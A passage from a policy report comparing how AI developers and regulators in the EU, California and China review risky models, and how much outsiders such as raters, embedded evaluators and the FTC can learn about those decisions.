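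Signatories also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and to going ahead only if they judge that a model meets them. They send the Commission's AI Office their framework and, normally by the time they release a model, a report on it that includes their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. They don't have to wait for the AI Office to agree, but it does receive their full reasoning. In California, by contrast, the public gets a summary and the state receives no separate report on an ordinary release.

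Signatories to the code also commit to letting staff challenge decisions about risk, telling them each year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors, who report violations of the AI Act.

### China requires a committee

China's general rules on ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, apply to companies as well as universities. An organisation whose work in fields such as AI involves ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. The committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of the members at a meeting must agree to a decision. The committee also needs procedures for keeping records and managing conflicts of interest.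 The organisation must register the committee on a national platform and file a yearly report on its work.

In March 2026 ten government departments adopted further measures specifically for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and announced them on 3 April. A company can have its own committee carry out the review or hire an outside service centre. Three kinds of work also need a second review by experts, as officials explained in China Electronics News:

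- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide "social consciousness";
- highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

A popular chatbot could well belong in the second group. The committee or centre reviews the project first, and the company then applies for the expert review to the local authorities or, if the central government owns the company, to the relevant ministry. The experts check whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and reply within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. It normally checks the project again at least every six months, and a significant change in the risk requires a new review.

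This is the closest equivalent to an IRB for AI, but it is broader because it also covers effects on society. Reviewers must consider whether the work has social value and improves human well-being, according to GMT8 Press's translation. They must also examine, for example, how a company selects its training data (Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026).

The review also has political purposes. Under the 2025 draft, committees had to confirm that a technology would not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", in the words of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. A committee with real power could block a system that helped people criticise the government as well as one that was dangerous.

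There is little public evidence on how these committees behave inside Chinese companies, including whether they regularly refuse projects or exist mainly to satisfy inspectors. In May 2026 the government began a pilot programme in regions with national AI pilot zones to explore practical ways of carrying out the reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). This suggests officials had not yet settled on a method more than two years after the general rules took effect.

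### If the chief executive overrules the committee

Suppose that in December 2026 the safety committee at a large American developer concludes that a new model gives too much help with biological weapons. The committee recommends holding the model back, but the chief executive releases it anyway.

In California, the company has not broken the law by overruling the committee if its framework makes the committee advisory, as OpenAI's does. If the framework requires the committee's consent, the company has violated SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. It could also owe a penalty if its system card was materially misleading about the risk, for example by implying that reviewers had found no serious concern. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state would probably learn of the dispute only if an employee reported it. Directors might hear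 of it through the anonymous channel, but possibly not until the next quarterly report.

The release doesn't violate New York's RAISE Act, because the Act isn't yet in force. From January, the answer there would be much the same as in California, except that the public might at least learn in advance from a detailed framework who had the final decision. From 2028, an outside auditor in Illinois might find the committee's objection, though probably long after the release.

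If the company has signed the European code and sells the model in the EU, the chief executive needs a documented judgement that the risks are acceptable. The chief executive can overrule the committee without breaking the code if that judgement follows the company's criteria. Skipping the judgement or ignoring the criteria breaks a commitment, and the Commission can investigate whether the company has also violated the AI Act. The AI Office would receive the company's justification but might not learn that the committee had objected unless it asked for the internal documents or an employee came forward.

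A Chinese company in the same position would more clearly break the rules, at least if the committee objected before development began, because going ahead without its approval is a violation under the general measures. If the committee had approved the project earlier and objected only to the release, whether the company broke the rules would depend largely on whether the committee used its power to suspend or end work during a follow-up check. Officials might learn of the dispute through the expert review or the yearly report, though the company writes that report. A chief executive could also avoid the conflict by appointing more agreeable members, since the company sets up the committee.

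## What can outsiders learn about the decisions?

Google's withdrawal from the drone contest became public because someone let Bloomberg see the records. Without a leak, a lawsuit or a complaint like the one to the SEC, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish, mostly in yearly responsibility reports, safety frameworks and the system cards that come with new models. The table shows only what five companies had disclosed about their reviews in such documents by early December 2026.

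| Company | Review body | Members | Criteria | Caseload | Outcomes | Reasons | Dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | RSC's co-chairs; nobody on the Launch Review forum | Yes | More than 500 in 2023 | Selected cases | Selected cases and frontier models | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | The head of the office; reviewers' professions | Yes | Yes, yearly | Selected cases | Selected cases | No |
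| OpenAI | Yes | The board committee only | Yes | No | Risk ratings of released models | System cards | Once, after a failure |
| Anthropic | Yes, two officials | Yes | Yes | No | Released models and a few others | Risk Reports, with redactions | Sent to the board and the Trust only |
| Meta (frontier models) | Yes, a leadership team | No | Yes | No | Released models | Model cards | No |

The companies usually disclose nothing about their reviews beyond the criteria. Microsoft also publishes yearly case counts, but none of the five companies is known to publish a count of outcomes.

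The reasons are also less informative than they look. A system card explains why a company released a model, so a model that reviewers rejected normally doesn't get one. OpenAI's cards are among the better ones. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, the company reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached the High threshold. This told readers what a named review body had concluded, but not whether any of its members disagreed. The only dissent in the table came from some testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update, which the company disclosed after the update had failed in public.

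The filings under the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework, in which companies describe how they follow a G7 code of conduct, don't provide the missing information about decisions. The questions about testing cover a company's methods, so a company can answer them fully without describing a single decision. In its 2025 filing, Google explained that some outside testers of Gemini 1.5 worked full-time and others one or two days a week, but it did not name the "governance groups" that received their results.

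Companies publish counts of other activities. Google reported more than 350 exercises by one of its adversarial testing teams in 2025. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) cites over 11,000 submissions to the company's security response centre and over 3,000 engineers who attended workshops on threats to AI agents. Companies that keep such counts could presumably also count the projects and launches they refuse.

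### Google's reports in 2022 and 2026

Google used to disclose more about ordinary reviews. In its 2022 report, it named products whose teams had requested reviews, including Search, YouTube and Ads. It said that its language model LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews, and that most projects were approved if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. It also published part of a draft method for judging surveillance projects. In that draft, reviewers considered the system's purpose, then whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and finally possible safeguards.

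The most detailed case was Google's image generator, Imagen. The reviewers worried about violence, pornography, stereotypes and fake images of real people, and Google blocked the model from drawing people, even in tests inside the company. Employees who tried the model were disappointed, because other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that existing software could recognise and block the realistic ones, so Google relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces.

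Google still declined to release Imagen to the public. Early tests had found that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. The account includes a restriction, an internal complaint, the evidence that changed the rule, and the reasons for not releasing the model. Google chose which case to describe and doesn't say who made the decision, but a reader can follow the argument and disagree with it.

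Google's 2026 report contains no comparable account of a disputed project. It covers the review forums in one paragraph and omits the number of reviews. Its case studies describe safeguards in finished products, such as a requirement that Chrome's AI agent get a person's confirmation before making a payment.

Google has become more open about frontier models, however. With Gemini 3 it published a separate report on how it tested the model against its Critical Capability Levels and why it considered the model safe to deploy, and it named several of the outside evaluators. In 2022 Google had no frontier safety framework to report against. Outsiders can now learn more than before about why Google released its main model, but less about how it reviews everything else, including the customer deals and product features that made up much of the older work.

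### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Companies decide when to publish even the most established kind of disclosure, the model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, although it presented the model as its most capable yet. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised to publish such information in commitments made at the White House in July 2023, under the G7 code that October, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

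Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. It called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and explained that the model was still a "preview". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promises one detailed technical report per model family, to be published after the 2.5 series is generally available. The longer report came out in late June. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google kept some of its safety findings for a separate audit.

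The explanation is consistent, but it lets Google decide when its promise takes effect. Calling a model a preview doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous answer does, and people could already use this preview through Google's AI Studio. The company was also making it widely available to American college students.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought that either Google had not finished its safety tests or it had a new policy of withholding the results until general release. In the first case, the reviewers approved a model without the evidence they needed, but in the second they may have done their job properly and Google merely published the results late. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued more bluntly that without a model card the public had no idea whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

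That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). In the letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among those checking Gemini 2.5, but it told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. The lawmakers were right to ask for dates, because a test that starts after launch can't help reviewers decide whether to launch.

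OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model "not a frontier model", and critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 as short on detail as Google's. California now requires the largest developers to publish some of this information when they release a new model, so a delay like Google's could now break the law.

### How outside raters score the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey to judge eight companies in six areas, including governance and accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five each received a D or lower.

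The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure with 100 yes-or-no indicators. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed many of the indicators and some of the companies they scored, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive.

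Neither result is a grade for project-level review. Most of the transparency indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use a model, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that outsiders know how its AI Ethics Board decides a case. The safety index covers governance, but a company's overall grade also reflects its safety tests and plans for controlling much more powerful systems.

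Raters who work from documents also can't see whether people follow those documents. Someone who read Google's 2022 report would probably have given its review process good marks, months before two reviewers reportedly recommended delaying Bard, without success. Raters also can't report what a company leaves vague. The AI Agent Index, an online catalogue hosted by MIT, says only that "external raters" help to test the Gemini app, because Google doesn't name them. The same limits apply to the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave companies' safety frameworks.

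### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 a few outsiders got access to more than documents. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses risks that arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and risks that depend on the company's procedures. A tester with a finished model can find out whether it helps with a cyberattack, but not what the company does when an employee reports a problem. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

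*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR now had access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic likens the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners have legal authority and Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement.

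Embedded evaluators can generally see release decisions, judging by Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which describes a separate arrangement with the consulting firm. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed" and to speak directly to employees. It admits that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. METR has already read some of the material behind Anthropic's decisions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review, where a disagreement between colleagues would be likely to show up.

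In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

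Anthropic had more power over METR under the older terms but exercised it less. The company could have vetoed the whole review when Jurkovic and colleagues examined another part of the August Risk Report, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, those reviewers had seen much less. Evaluators with deeper access may reach better-supported conclusions but be less free to explain them, because they see more secrets.

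A disagreement over the August report shows why a reader might want the explanation. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company wrote there that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

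The public sentence was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence didn't show how close the judgment was, and that judgment helps determine whether a model counts as "highly capable" under the company's policy and may need an outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

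OpenAI took a similar step in mid-November, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope, which determines whether it can examine a release decision. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for an assessment of a release than for a general study of risk, because the model may already be in use when the findings come out.

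Money could also affect what evaluators are willing to write. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and usage credits. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

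Companies can still choose which outsiders get access. In September 2026, a month before announcing METR's new access, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A regulator with subpoena power can demand information that a company hasn't offered to share. In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, opened that summer, of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic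 said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

Documents of this kind could include review records. If a company had told customers that a product was safe while its own reviewers were recommending a delay, the FTC could compare the two. The public may never see that comparison, because federal law generally keeps material from such investigations confidential, but it could come out in a court case or in the text of a settlement, as the terms of Meta's privacy reviews did in 2019.

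### How much should companies publish?

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A bank that asks about a lending tool has a right to expect that the company won't publish its plans, especially if an ethics committee rejected them. If reviewers delay a model because it can break into a widely used program, publishing the reason before anyone has fixed the program would help attackers. Reviewers may also be less frank when they expect outsiders to read their comments. A committee member who would say "this will hurt people, and we know it" in a private meeting might write "further consideration may be warranted" for publication.

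These reasons justify withholding names, technical details and transcripts, but not everything, as the companies' own disclosures show. Microsoft explained why it refused the police request for facial recognition at traffic stops without naming the agency. Google's account of its lending decision didn't name the client either. Both accounts reflect well on the companies, but if they can safely publish these, they can probably publish less flattering ones too.

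The simplest improvement would be for companies to publish review outcomes once a year. Suppose a company received 450 cases, about as many as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team. It could report that teams withdrew 30 of them and that reviewers approved 300 as submitted, attached conditions to 100, put 12 on hold and blocked 8. Readers would then know that reviewers changed, paused or refused 120 of the 420 remaining cases, or 29%. The number of times executives overturned the reviewers would be as useful as all the other figures combined. If executives had reversed six of the eight blocks, the review body would look much weaker than it would from the eight blocks alone.

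Counts are easy to manipulate. Reviewers could attach trivial conditions to look busy, and a company could persuade teams to withdraw a project before an embarrassing refusal. The company should therefore publish a short digest of anonymised cases with the counts, giving the proposal, the decision, the main reason and any serious disagreement. If it has so few refusals that readers could guess the customer, it could combine several years or wait until the deal is no longer recent.

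Medicine offers a precedent for publishing review decisions. The European Medicines Agency publishes its assessments of both approved and refused drugs, including the views of committee members who disagreed with the majority, after removing commercially confidential information. Drug companies have many trade secrets and still do business in Europe. However, the agency is a public regulator that must publish by law, whereas an AI company would have to volunteer evidence that its critics, its competitors and people suing it could use.

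A company's digest would therefore probably leave out its worst cases unless somebody checked it. Embedded evaluators could check it without publishing confidential files. They could read the full list of decisions, compare it with the digest, and state whether the omissions would change a reader's view. Similarly, METR can already disclose whether its findings depend on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.
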